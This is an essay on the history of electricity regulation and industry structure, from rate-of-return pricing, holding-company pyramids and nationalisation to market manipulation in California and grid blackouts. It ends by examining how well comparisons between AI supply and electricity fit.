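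Commissions set prices by a method known as rate-of-return regulation. The regulator adds up the utility's operating costs, then adds a permitted profit on the money invested in plant and wires, called the rate base:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (permitted rate of return × rate base)

Suppose a utility has a rate base of $100 million and annual operating costs of $12 million, including depreciation and taxes. If the commission permits a 7% return on the rate base, the utility may collect $12 million plus $7 million, or $19 million a year. With sales of a billion kilowatt-hours, its average price is 1.9 cents.

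This gave investors confidence to pay for equipment that would take decades to earn back its cost, but it weakened the utility's reasons to economise. If the utility in the example saves $1 million on fuel, the commission can pass the whole saving to customers at the next review. If it spends $10 million on a new plant, its permitted profit rises by $700,000 a year. If financing the plant costs only 5%, or $500,000 a year, the owners gain $200,000 a year, even if a cheaper repair would have done the job. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. A commission can refuse to count wasteful investment, but it must first recognise the waste, and the utility usually knows far more about its own system.

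### Who wanted regulation?

One explanation for these commissions is that voters and reformers wanted protection from monopoly prices. Unlike hotels and factories, households could not generate their own electricity, and by the early twentieth century many had only one possible supplier. On this view, the utilities accepted regulation because the public would not tolerate an unregulated monopoly.

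Another explanation is that the utilities wanted regulation to protect them. The bargain that Insull urged on his trade association would keep out competitors and weaken the case for municipal ownership, in which a city runs its own electricity supply and sets the price. Phenomenal World argues that the industry promoted state regulation mainly to stop the movement for municipal ownership, and quotes Insull's 1910 warning that "the obligations of monopoly must be accepted".

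City ownership was a serious threat to the private monopolies. By 1899 New York's smaller gas companies had all become subsidiaries of Consolidated Gas. Workers who had lost their jobs petitioned officials to let the city run its own gas works. Consolidated Gas merged with the Edison company the following year. By the 1920s more than two thousand American towns and cities owned electric systems, most of them small.

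The two explanations are compatible. In the worked example, a price of 1.9 cents protects customers from a monopolist that would charge 3 cents, and protects the owners from a rival or city council that would sell at 1.5 cents. Insull's words are good evidence that utility leaders expected to benefit, but not of how much customers gained or lost. The effect on customers depended on whether a commission could find out what the service cost, and corporate structure soon made this much harder.

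### How holding companies escaped the states

A holding company is a firm whose main assets are shares in other firms. In the 1920s, holding companies bought up local utilities across the country. Some were useful, because a small-town utility could get cheaper loans and better engineers through a large group than on its own. But the structure also let a few people control huge systems with very little of their own money.

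In a hypothetical pyramid built on the $100 million utility, voting shares make up 20% of the capital at every level, and half of the voting shares are enough for control. The rest of the capital comes from bonds and non-voting shares, whose owners receive income but have no say in running the company.

| Company | What it owns | Bonds and non-voting shares | Voting shares | Cost of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
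| Operating utility | $100 million of plant | $80 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| First holding company | $10 million of the utility's voting shares | $8 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Second holding company | $1 million of the first holding company's voting shares | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |

Each level divides the cost of control by ten, since half of 20% is 10%. Someone who puts $100,000 into the top company can choose the management of a utility with $100 million of plant. In practice a smaller holding could be enough, because thousands of scattered shareholders rarely voted together.

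The pyramid also magnified profits and losses. Suppose the bonds and non-voting shares pay 6% at each level, and each company passes on whatever is left to its voting shareholders. The utility earns its permitted $7 million, pays out $4.8 million, and has $2.2 million left for its voting shareholders. The first holding company gets half of this, $1.1 million, and has $620,000 left after paying its own bondholders and non-voting shareholders. Half of that goes to the second holding company, which ends up with about $262,000 for voting shares that cost $200,000, a return of 131% in one year.

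If the utility's earnings fall by a fifth, to $5.6 million, it can still pay its own bondholders, but only $800,000 is left for the voting shares. The first holding company receives $400,000 of this but owes its investors $480,000, so it cannot pay them in full and the second holding company gets nothing. The fall ruins both holding companies, although the utility remains solvent.

State commissions could set the prices that local utilities charged, but they had little power over the holding companies that controlled those utilities. A holding company was often in another state and sold no electricity itself. It could profit by overcharging a utility for management or construction, and the overcharges looked like ordinary costs. If a utility sold 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year and the commission accepted $1 million in overcharges, customers paid an extra 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. Companies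 in the same group could also sell plant to one another at inflated prices, which raised the rate base, the value of the assets on which a utility was allowed to earn a return. If the rate base rose by $20 million without any new generators, a 7% return would add $1.4 million a year to customers' bills.

Sales across state borders exposed another gap in regulation. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of wholesale electricity sold to a utility in another state, and no federal agency could regulate it then. In 1928 the Federal Trade Commission began a long investigation of the holding companies.

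By 1932 the eight largest holding companies controlled roughly three quarters of the investor-owned electricity industry. Customers still dealt with a local utility and its state commission, so the industry could look much less concentrated than it was. Having a separate regulator in each state did not stop a few multistate groups from gaining control.

### Insull's collapse and the 1935 Act

Insull, whose pricing had helped to build Chicago's central stations, also built one of the largest holding-company groups. The group borrowed heavily, partly to defend his control against outside investors. Share prices fell after 1929, and the loans came due when the group's assets were worth far less. It collapsed in 1932. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* puts investors' losses at more than $2 billion. Insull fled to Europe to avoid charges of larceny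 and embezzlement, but juries acquitted him after he returned.

The power stations survived the financial failure. Kshirsagar notes that plants and lines built in this period had useful lives of forty to fifty years, and that manufacturers kept benefiting from them long after the original investors had lost their money. Many of those investors were ordinary households, including customers who had bought shares from utility employees. The state commissions oversaw electricity prices, and protecting investors was largely outside their responsibilities.

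Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935, despite intense industry lobbying. The Act required holding companies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal financial markets regulator, and gave the commission powers over their finances and their dealings with subsidiaries. A group could generally keep only one connected regional system, plus a few others if it met strict conditions. The Act also barred more than two layers of holding companies and required the commission to correct unfair distributions of voting power. A companion law gave federal regulators control over wholesale electricity sales between states.

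Most of the break-ups happened in the 1940s, after the companies had fought the law in court. The Act dismantled the pyramids and reduced the number of people who could control utilities in many states at once, but it did not bring competition to customers. Someone in Chicago still had only one electricity supplier, which usually owned the power stations, the long-distance lines and the local wires.

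### Public and cooperative power

A publicly owned utility has no private shareholders whose interests a commission has to restrain. In a municipal utility, the city council or an elected board decides what to build and how much to charge, and voters can replace it. Los Angeles, Seattle and Cleveland ran large municipal systems. Voters are not always attentive, though, and a council can use electricity revenue to keep taxes down.

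The federal government went further with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that Congress created in 1933. The TVA built dams for navigation and flood control as well as electricity, and sold its power mainly to municipal utilities and cooperatives. Its supporters wanted a "yardstick" for judging private prices. Households served by the TVA's early utility customers paid 3 cents for each of their first 50 kilowatt-hours a month and less after that, while the national household average was still 4.32 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1937.

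Private utilities said it was unfair to use the TVA's prices as a yardstick for their own. The TVA could borrow cheaply, paid less in tax, and charged part of the cost of its dams to flood control and navigation, so its low prices could not show how much of a private utility's price was waste. But households served by the TVA used much more electricity when it cost less, which utilities had often doubted would happen.

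The regulated monopolies' failure to serve farms was clearer. In the mid-1930s, only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a utility. A duty to serve did not normally require a utility to build miles of new line at its own expense, and utilities built in towns because they could make more money there. If a mile of line costs $1,500 and reaches three farms, it costs $500 per customer. In a town where the same mile reaches fifty houses, it costs $30 per customer.

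The Rural Electrification Administration, which President Franklin Roosevelt set up in 1935, made low-interest loans to customer-owned cooperatives. The cooperatives built and owned the local lines, and often bought their electricity from larger producers. Rural electrification was nearly complete in under two decades. This is some of the best evidence for public finance, since private companies had mostly declined to serve these customers for decades. It is weaker evidence against large power stations, because generation stayed concentrated and many cooperatives depended on it.

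Phenomenal World reports that publicly owned utilities also charged households less than investor-owned utilities in every year from 2000 to 2024, a period when investor-owned utilities' rates rose from 8.53 to 16.50 cents per kilowatt-hour. Part of the price gap between the two may come from cheaper capital, since investor-owned utilities typically earn a permitted return of around 9.7% on shareholders' money, while the US Treasury can borrow at about 5%. The difference across all capital is smaller, because private utilities borrow too. Some public utilities also have access to cheap federal hydropower. Comparing prices alone cannot separate these advantages from better management.

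### Britain from local systems to nationalisation

Britain had the opposite problem from the American states. An 1882 law gave local authorities the right to buy out private electricity companies after 21 years, a period Parliament extended to 42 years in 1888. Few companies could grow across council boundaries. By the 1920s Britain had hundreds of suppliers using different voltages and frequencies, and many of their stations were too small to generate electricity as cheaply as the best American ones.

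Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926 to connect Britain's power stations. The board built a national network of high-voltage lines, the grid, and chose the most efficient stations to supply it. Owners kept their stations but ran them under the board's instructions. The cheapest available stations were used first, an arrangement now called a merit order. The board bought the stations' output and sold it wholesale to local suppliers. It was a public body, but Clarke and Cooke describe it as closer to a commercial enterprise than a nationalised industry, with high salaries, considerable autonomy and loans that the government did not guarantee. They write that Britain caught up with American best practice within nine years.

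Clarke and Cooke make two serious errors about ownership. They credit the nationalisation of generation with making the grid possible, but councils and private companies still owned the power stations when the board built it. They also date central public ownership of local distribution to around 1928, but the councils and companies kept the local wires for another two decades. Clarke and Cooke suggest that grids tend not to appear in uncoordinated private markets, because investors want guaranteed returns and a guarantee removes their reason to spend carefully. However, American utilities did build extensive transmission lines under regulated returns, mostly within their own territories, so the main difficulty was getting separate owners to build across boundaries.

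The grid was largely complete by 1933. The board had solved the problem of coordinating the stations, but local distribution remained divided among more than 500 undertakings, and attempts to merge them voluntarily made little progress. The Labour government's Electricity Act of 1947 transferred the undertakings to public ownership. From April 1948 a central authority ran the power stations and the main transmission lines in most of Britain, and fourteen area boards sold electricity to customers.

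## Why did electricity generation spread out again while the grid stayed coordinated?

For most of the twentieth century, utilities cut the cost of electricity by buying bigger turbines. Samuel Insull's company in Chicago installed a 5-megawatt unit in 1905 and a 208-megawatt one in 1929, and by 1972 American utilities were buying units of 1,300 megawatts. Some of the saving came from geometry, since a steam pipe with three times the circumference carries about nine times as much steam. Hirsh and Sovacool report in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* that households paid about 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970, in 2004 prices.

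Steam plants stopped improving in the 1960s and 1970s. The best ones turned about 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, but they broke down so often that managers went back to less efficient designs. Units above 1,000 megawatts had distorted turbine blades and furnace faults. Large units also need more backup. A utility with a single 1,000-megawatt unit needs 1,000 megawatts in reserve in case it fails, while a utility with ten 100-megawatt units needs only 100 to cover the loss of any one. When fuel prices jumped in 1973, utilities had no better machines to offset the increase and had to ask regulators for higher rates.

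### When larger firms stopped being cheaper

In 1976 the economists Christensen and Greene tested whether large generating companies still had a cost advantage. They compared American firms in 1955 and again in 1970, using a translog cost function, an equation that lets the effect of size vary between small and large firms. In simplified form:

ln(cost) = a + b × ln(output) + ½c × (ln(output))² + terms for the prices of fuel, labour and capital

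The slope of this curve, b + c × ln(output), is the percentage rise in cost when output rises by 1%. If the slope is 0.8, doubling output multiplies total cost by about 1.74, so the average cost per kilowatt-hour falls by 13%. If the slope is 1, doubling output doubles total cost, so the larger firm has no cost advantage. Quantargo's documentation of the 1970 data lists 123 observations of firms' costs, output and input prices.

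In 1955 nearly all the firms could have cut their average costs by growing. By 1970 most of the country's electricity came from firms whose average costs would barely have changed if they had grown. Christensen and Greene concluded that efficient production did not require a few extremely large firms, and that competition in generation would not sacrifice economies of scale.

Small firms were still inefficient. Huettner and Landon (1978) found in *Electric Utilities* that the cost curve levelled off at about 19.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 3,800 megawatts of capacity. The United States generated roughly 1,500 billion kilowatt-hours in 1970, enough for about 75 firms of that size, but a single region might have room for only a few.

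Huettner and Landon also criticised the study for covering only generation costs, about half of a utility's total, and for treating each holding company as one firm even if its subsidiaries worked largely apart. In their own analysis of 74 utilities in 1971, production expenses per kilowatt-hour fell with size and then rose. Their coefficients imply that expenses were lowest at around 1,500 megawatts, so the largest firms may have been at a disadvantage. Later work supports the general trend. A replication by Bernstein and Parmeter (2019) found that returns to scale in generation declined between 1955 and 1996, according to *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications.

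Engineering studies still found large economies of scale in transmission and distribution, so it made no sense to run a second set of wires down every street. Generation and wires had developed within the same companies, but only the wires still looked like a natural monopoly. Combined-cycle plants widened this difference. In these plants, a gas turbine generates electricity and its hot exhaust raises steam for a second turbine. They were efficient at a smaller size and cost less to build, which Knowledge Problem credits with making wholesale competition more practical.

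### The 1978 law that opened generation

Independent generators had little use for cheaper machines if the local utility would not buy their electricity. Congress changed this with the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA), which it passed mainly to save energy. Section 210 required utilities to buy from cogenerators, which produce both electricity and useful heat, and from small producers using renewable or waste fuels. Counsel Stack's *Cogeneration and small power production* puts the size limit for small producers at 80 megawatts. Paper mills had used cogeneration for decades, and it could put half or more of the fuel's energy to use.

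The law capped the price at the utility's "incremental cost", which the U.S. Code defines as what the utility would otherwise have spent to generate or buy the same electricity. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity, required utilities to pay the full amount. If a utility would have spent 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and an independent plant could produce for 4, the independent plant kept the 2-cent difference and customers paid the same as before. FERC considered giving customers part of the difference, but decided that they would save very little and that fewer plants might be built. Long contracts were risky for customers. If the utility promised 6 cents for twenty years and its own cost then fell to 3, customers overpaid until the contract ended.

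PURPA also allowed FERC to exempt the new plants from much of the regulation that applied to utilities, including the 1935 holding company law, as FERC's *Order 70* describes. Independent producers could match the utilities' costs in many cases. This undermined the reason for giving utilities a monopoly over generation, though Congress had not intended that.

### Separating generation from the wires

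A utility that owned the only transmission line could still refuse to carry a competitor's power or charge too much to do so. A 1992 law let FERC order access case by case, and in 1996 FERC made access a general requirement with Order 888, *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996). The order required utilities that owned interstate lines to publish terms open to everyone and apply the same terms to their own wholesale business. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells hydropower in the Pacific Northwest, had to run its power and transmission services as separate entities, according to BPA's *How two FERC orders revolutionized the power utility industry* (2024).

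Order 888 did not require utilities to sell any assets. A stricter remedy is structural separation, which bars the owner of an essential facility from competing in the markets that depend on it. The states decided how far to go, because they kept authority over local distribution and retail supply. Hirsh (2013), in *Fifteen years later*, counts 23 states that by October 2000 had passed laws allowing customers to choose a supplier. Some states required or encouraged utilities to sell their power stations, and others kept the integrated monopoly.

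Britain went further and faster with the Electricity Act of 1989, which broke up a nationalised industry that had too many power stations and poor control of its costs. In England and Wales, the government divided the state generating company into three generators and a separate company for the high-voltage grid. Privatisation brought little competition at first because two of the new generators, National Power and PowerGen, owned most of the plants that set the wholesale price. In the mid-1990s the regulator pressed them to dispose of some. Ownership later became much more dispersed, and Watt-Logic, an energy consultant's blog, counted more than 450 licensed generators around 2021.

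### Rooftop solar and batteries

Solar panels made it practical for households to generate electricity, which almost none had done in Insull's time. By the end of 2024, Australia had more than four million rooftop systems, on about a third of its homes. Large batteries also spread quickly, and American grids had about 26 gigawatts of them by the same date. The batteries let their owners store electricity at midday and sell it in the evening.

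Small systems can spread even when they are not the cheapest source of electricity. A household compares the cost of power from its panels with the retail price, which includes the cost of the wires, while a solar farm has to compete with the wholesale price. If retail electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour and rooftop power costs 12, the household saves money even if a solar farm could generate for 5. But the household still uses the grid at night. If it pays for the wires only through its reduced purchases, other customers have to make up the difference.

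*Centralized and decentral approaches to succeed the 100% energiewende in Germany* (Kendziorski, Göke and colleagues, 2022) compares two designs for a fully renewable German system around 2040. The centralised design has 50 gigawatts of offshore wind and new transmission lines to carry its output. The decentralised design keeps transmission at its 2022 level and adds more solar panels and batteries near customers. The total costs were about the same, even though the paper assumes that rooftop panels would cost €588 per kilowatt, against €317 for panels on open ground. Savings on transmission can therefore offset a good deal of extra cost in generation.

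The comparison is about where to put the equipment. In both designs, every investment and plant schedule comes from a single calculation that assumes demand is fully known. Real owners have different information and interests, and coordinating them costs money. The model uses a simplified grid that does not follow the physics of alternating-current flows, so it cannot show whether either design would keep voltages stable.

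### Why one operator still balances the system

On an alternating-current grid, the large generators spin in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 or 60 cycles a second. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If customers draw less, the frequency rises. When it moves too far in either direction, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage, which can worsen the imbalance. All this can happen in seconds, too quickly for hundreds of owners to negotiate a response.

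A system operator forecasts demand for the whole grid, chooses which plants will run, and corrects the schedule as conditions change. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts and three plants each offer 60 megawatts, A at $20 per megawatt-hour, B at $30 and C at $70. The operator runs A at 60 megawatts and B at 40. If the line from A can carry only 50, the operator runs A and B at 50 each. It may also pay C to stand ready in case B fails. Three competing companies can own the plants, and the operator doesn't have to own any of them.

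Britain's grid board had already separated ownership from dispatch in the 1930s, when it dispatched power stations that belonged to councils and private companies. In modern markets, owners decide what to build and what price to ask, but once a plant is scheduled, its owner risks a penalty for ignoring the grid operator's instructions. A writer quoted by the Phoenix Center in 1998 compared independent system operators to air-traffic controllers, who direct aircraft they don't own.

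The comparison also shows why an operator should be independent. An operator that owned plant A could find reasons to run it ahead of plant B, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it was being cautious or favouring its own plant. In October 2024 the British government bought the country's system operator from National Grid, which owned transmission lines, and made it a separate public body.

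*Would Thomas Edison Recognize Today's Grid?* argues that cheap sensors, software and communications now let contracts and prices handle some of the coordination that once had to happen inside a single company. Watt-Logic doubts that local balancing could replace the national system, because few British cities or districts could meet their own demand without power from large plants elsewhere. A local market can reduce the grid operator's work, but a town that imports power on a windless winter evening still depends on the operator.

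### Market manipulation in California

California's new market opened in March 1998, with wholesale prices just below $20 per megawatt-hour, down from about $24 before. The state had frozen retail prices for most customers while the utilities paid off old debts. The utilities had sold many of their power stations and had to buy electricity in hourly and daily markets, because the rules barred them from signing long-term contracts at fixed prices. This arrangement worked well while wholesale prices were low.

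Prices began to rise steeply in May 2000. A dry year had reduced hydropower from neighbouring states, natural gas had become expensive, and demand was growing. Generating companies also took plants out of service. They blamed maintenance and pollution limits, but recordings of their employees appear to support the accusation that some companies withheld power to raise the price.

Withholding power can be very profitable in a tight market. Suppose a company owns ten 100-megawatt plants that cost $50 per megawatt-hour to run, and the market price is $60. Running all ten earns it $10,000 an hour. If closing one pushes the price up to $150, the other nine earn $90,000 an hour. Rivals normally prevent this by supplying the missing power, but in California few had spare capacity, and customers whose prices were frozen had no reason to use less. Traders at the energy company Enron also profited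 in other ways. In one scheme, they scheduled power in a loop and collected payments for relieving congestion on the lines without delivering any electricity.

The two largest utilities were paying 30 cents or more per kilowatt-hour for power and could charge customers only about 6 cents. Pacific Gas and Electric declared bankruptcy in April 2001. By Hirsh's count, reserves fell below 1.5% in 38 emergencies in the first half of the year, and operators cut off groups of customers for 60 to 90 minutes at a time. About 1.5 million customers lost power over two days in March.

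California began buying electricity for the utilities and signed $43 billion of long-term contracts at about $70 per megawatt-hour. By early 2002 the market price had fallen to between $30 and $35. The state ended customers' right to choose a supplier in September 2001, and FERC imposed price limits across the western states. In 2005 Congress banned manipulation of wholesale electricity markets, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The same law repealed the 1935 Act that had broken up the holding companies.

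Pennsylvania passed its own law a few months after California, opened its market in 1999 and avoided a similar crisis. Its utilities could keep their plants and sign long-term contracts. It also had surplus capacity and belonged to PJM, an established regional grid. The contrast suggests that California's market rules caused much of its crisis, though Pennsylvania's surplus makes it a poor test of how its own rules would work in a shortage.

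### Blackouts on connected grids

Connecting regions lets them share reserves, but it also lets a fault spread. If five lines each carry 85% of their limit and one disconnects, each of the other four has to carry about 106%. Their protective equipment may then disconnect them as well.

On 9 November 1965 a relay at a hydroelectric station in Ontario disconnected one of five lines because the relay was set too low for the power the line was carrying. The other four lines soon disconnected too, and the resulting power surge broke up the grid across Ontario and the north-eastern United States. About 30 million people lost power, some for 13 hours. In 1968 the utilities set up a council, now known as NERC, to write reliability standards, but compliance was voluntary.

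The next failure on this scale, in August 2003, showed that voluntary standards guaranteed little. High-voltage lines in Ohio touched trees that FirstEnergy, the local utility, had allowed to grow too tall. Its alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how many lines they were losing, and the regional coordinator also lacked reliable information about the grid. The cascade cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The investigators' findings about trees and alarms point more directly to poor maintenance and monitoring than to deregulation, which Hirsh notes some people blamed. An integrated monopoly can neglect maintenance and monitoring too. The 2005 law made reliability standards mandatory, and NERC could enforce them with fines from 2007.

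The blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had a different cause, excessive voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment on the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by producing reactive power, which operators need generators or coils called shunt reactors to absorb.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of European grid operators, reconstructs the sequence. Operators had calmed swings in power flows, but the steps they took reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage. At 12:32:57 a disconnection in Granada removed 355 megawatts of generation. Those plants had also been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further. Plants producing another 727 megawatts disconnected 19 seconds later, and 928 megawatts more were lost within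 a second. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links with France and Morocco. Automatic defences cut off customers. This helps when generation is short, but it also reduces the load on the lines, and it could not stop a surge in voltage.

More than 50 million people lived in the affected area. The outage stranded passengers on trains, and restoring the grid took about 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation.

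Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that critics blamed Spain's dependence on renewables, a charge that the government and some experts rejected. The panel found several faults. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional plants that were supposed to help control the voltage did not do so effectively. Operators switched shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Small generators, including household solar panels, also disconnected as the voltage rose.

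Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, recommended a voltage-control service covering every type of generator. It had an interest in emphasising the generators' failings, but the panel, led by experts from Austria and Hungary, also called for generators to control voltage better. In June 2025 Spain's regulator approved rules that let renewable plants provide voltage control. Thousands of separate owners can supply a grid safely only if their equipment responds to disturbances in compatible ways, and individual owners have little reason to arrange that themselves.

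### Do power stations carry politics?

Some writers have argued that a society's choice of power stations also determines how much authority it must accept. In *Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken?* (1976), the physicist Amory Lovins contrasted a "hard path" of large coal and nuclear stations with a "soft path" of efficiency and smaller renewable sources matched to people's needs. He thought large systems would leave decisions to distant experts and need protection from sabotage, while people could understand and control small ones. He also believed the two paths would compete for money and political support, so following one would close off the other.

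The political theorist Langdon Winner examined this kind of claim in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He distinguished technologies that require a certain form of authority to work from those that are only more compatible with one form than another. He considered the atomic bomb a clear example of the first kind, because no society could safely let just anyone control one. Nuclear power was harder to judge, but he suggested that if countries began recycling plutonium as reactor fuel, the danger of theft could lead governments to put workers and citizens under surveillance.

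The history of nuclear power partly supports his concern. France and the United States both built mainly pressurised-water reactors, and France built its early ones under a Westinghouse licence. A single state-controlled company ran the French plants, while dozens of private companies, municipal utilities and cooperatives owned American ones or shares in them. Similar reactors therefore worked under very different kinds of ownership. But the reactors in both countries needed national licensing, armed guards and strict accounting for nuclear material, none of which a household needs for its solar panels.

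Hirsh and Sovacool use Thomas Hughes's idea of "momentum" to explain why large systems are hard to change. Investment, training, regulation and habit keep them moving in the same direction, but people can still redirect them, as Congress did in 1978. Rooftop panels now share grids with nuclear stations, although Lovins expected that one path would exclude the other. *Would Thomas Edison Recognize Today's Grid?* argues that digital technology will decentralise electricity only if institutions allow small producers to connect and be paid.

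A household can avoid the system operator's control by disconnecting from the grid. It must then own enough panels and batteries for its worst winter week, or keep a generator in reserve, and most of that capacity will sit idle for the rest of the year. The same low load factor made isolated plants expensive in the 1890s, and it is the main reason most owners of solar panels stay connected.

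## Who compares AI to electricity, and how well does the comparison fit?

Executives, engineers and critics compare AI to electricity but draw different conclusions. Some expect a few large suppliers to dominate, as central power stations did. Others want governments to restrain those suppliers, or want someone to build an alternative.

### Who uses the comparison

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compares AI to electricity when he describes his company's business. In March 2026 he told an infrastructure conference that people would buy intelligence "from us on a meter", according to Dellinger's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* (2026). He also wanted intelligence to be "too cheap to meter", an old energy industry slogan that he admitted had not quite worked out. Dellinger explains that this would take many more data centres, because if demand outgrows the supply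 of compute, AI companies have to raise prices or leave some customers unserved.

In September Altman told G20 ministers that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea as refusing electricity a century ago. He admitted that he was biased and defending his business, as Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA “no es negociable”* (2026) reports. He was happy for each country to set its own rules and either build data centres or rent them abroad. A country that followed this advice would have access to AI, but OpenAI or another developer could still control the model.

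Some critics accept the comparison and use it to argue for regulation. *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?*, a column in the South African newspaper The Citizen, replies that electricity comes with circuit breakers, electricians and compliance certificates, so AI needs strict rules too. In *AI as a Public Utility*, Vanderbilt University law professor Sitaraman (2026) also starts from Altman's remark and asks which layers of AI supply need regulation and which tools of public utility law suit each one. Altman uses "utility" to mean a company that sells by the meter, but in law a utility usually also has duties to its customers.

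Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, made a more detailed comparison in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk from June 2025. He likened the cost of training a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to the cost of building a grid. Developers then charge by the token, a short piece of text, and customers expect quick answers, few interruptions and steady quality. Services such as OpenRouter let customers change models, much as a transfer switch switches a building from the grid to its own generator. But Karpathy did not think models were a commodity like electricity, and preferred to compare them to operating systems, with a few closed products such as Windows and an open alternative like Linux.

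Haldar, in *The case against local LLMs*, uses the history of factory generators to predict that most people will not run language models on their own machines. He writes that on-site generation was fairly short-lived and gave way to the grid because central supply spares customers the work of maintaining equipment. His point about labour is good, but many factories kept their generators for decades, often because they could also use the heat. Local models may likewise survive if they offer privacy or offline use that a central supplier cannot match.

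In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) lists electricity with railways, oil and the internet as technologies that changed who could take part in the economy and accumulate power. He accepts that AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier. He wants a well-funded research commons open to scientists from many institutions. He relies most on the internet as a precedent, because its open protocols let people build on it without asking permission.

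### The earlier use for cloud computing

The writer Nicholas Carr compared ordinary computing to electricity in a 2005 article, "The End of Corporate Computing". He predicted that companies would stop running their own data centres and buy computing from central suppliers over the internet. The article led to his 2008 book, *The Big Switch*.

Carr argued that thousands of companies were buying the same machines, running similar software and paying staff to do the same maintenance, while most of the capacity sat idle. In one study of six corporate data centres, most of the 1,000 servers used 10 to 35% of their processing power. IBM put the average for desktop computers at 5%. A central supplier could pool customers with different busy hours, as Insull had done in Chicago.

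The prediction was largely right. By 2015 Amazon's cloud business was bringing in $8 billion. A sceptical review, Ribbonfarm's *The Big Switch by Nicholas Carr* (2008), argued that the history of electricity implied that big computing utilities would soon emerge and might face antitrust suits.

Carr's history was less reliable. He wrote that factories produced about 60% of American electricity in 1907, but that was roughly the share from all producers other than utilities, including railways and tramways. Devine's figures suggest that factories owned only about a fifth of the country's generating capacity. Manufacturers giving up their generators was therefore only part of how electricity became centralised.

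Carr also noticed that computing could become more centralised than electricity. A utility can generate power centrally, but the lamps and motors have to be in the customer's building. A computing supplier can also run the applications, leaving the customer with little more than a screen and a keyboard. An AI supplier can take over still more, because its model can make many of the decisions about how to do a task.

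### The rival comparison with mainframes

Computing is a precedent for the opposite outcome. In the 1960s computers were so expensive that only large organisations could own them, and many users shared one mainframe. As chips became cheaper, individuals could buy desktop computers and later smartphones. In *AI Is Not Just a Utility*, a reply to Altman, Pietschmann expects AI to follow the same path.

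Pietschmann accepts that the best models may always need a data centre, but many everyday tasks do not need them. A small model on a phone can summarise a notification, tidy a paragraph or search the owner's files. It works offline, keeps the data on the device and costs almost nothing per use. Apple, Google and Microsoft already make models that can run on phones or laptops. He expects people to use large hosted models for difficult work and local ones for the rest.

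Karpathy also thinks AI is at a stage like computing in the 1960s, when computers were so expensive that people had to share them. Sharing is efficient because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. A data centre can use one reading to serve many customers at once, whereas a personal machine does all that reading for one person. Karpathy sees early signs of personal AI in small desktop computers such as Apple's Mac mini, which suit single-user work because the speed of that work depends mainly on memory.

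Idle time makes a personal machine more expensive still. Haldar prices an Apple computer suited to fairly large models at $8,549. That is about 33 cents an hour over three years, but if the owner uses it only 5% of the time, each hour of use costs about $6.50, before electricity. If a machine of the same ability cost $850, an hour of use would cost about 65 cents, and few people would worry about the waste. Pooling saves much less money when equipment is cheap, which helps explain why personal computers spread even though they were idle most of the time.

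AI hardware may not follow that pattern, because developers keep making larger models. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, recalls the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap machines to replace the mainframe and whose movement led to the Apple II. It points out that AI systems are getting bigger, since more computation and data make them more capable. The post still argues for decentralisation, but says that people and legislatures must choose it. Both trends could continue, with phones running models as good as today's best while the most capable models stayed in data centres. The outcome would then depend on how much the more capable models' advantage was worth.

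Moving a model onto a phone does not necessarily give the phone's owner control of the model. Apple or Google usually chooses the built-in model and can replace it with an update. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has much more control. Personal computers are a mixed precedent for local control, because many of their functions later moved to the cloud. In 2015 Carr wrote that a computing device without a connection was "pretty much useless".

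### Where AI differs from electricity

A kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station produced it, so a grid operator can rank stations by price and a commission can set a price per unit. Language models differ in ability and behaviour, so a thousand tokens from one are not equivalent to a thousand from another. Infobae reports that Altman called the token a silly unit. Regulators could not control AI prices the way state commissions controlled electricity prices, because a company could keep its price per token and substitute a weaker model.

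One AI supplier also may not be able to replace another. A business that has built its software around how one model behaves may get worse results from another, even if the new model scores higher on tests. Electricity was not uniform at first either. Britain, for example, had a mix of voltages. Common standards could make switching between AI models easier too, but they would not make the models' answers the same.

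Customers use up electricity, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them as often as they like. This weakens Haldar's comparison between a local model and a factory generator. The factory owner had to pay for a complete power plant, while someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only for the hardware to run it, because another organisation has already trained it.

Rooftop solar is also a poor guide to the risks of spreading powerful AI, because AI models can be copied. A household's panels supply a few kilowatts, but anyone with enough hardware can run a downloaded model at its full ability. Every copy of the weights also keeps working after the developer closes, so closing a developer doesn't end the supply the way closing a power station does.

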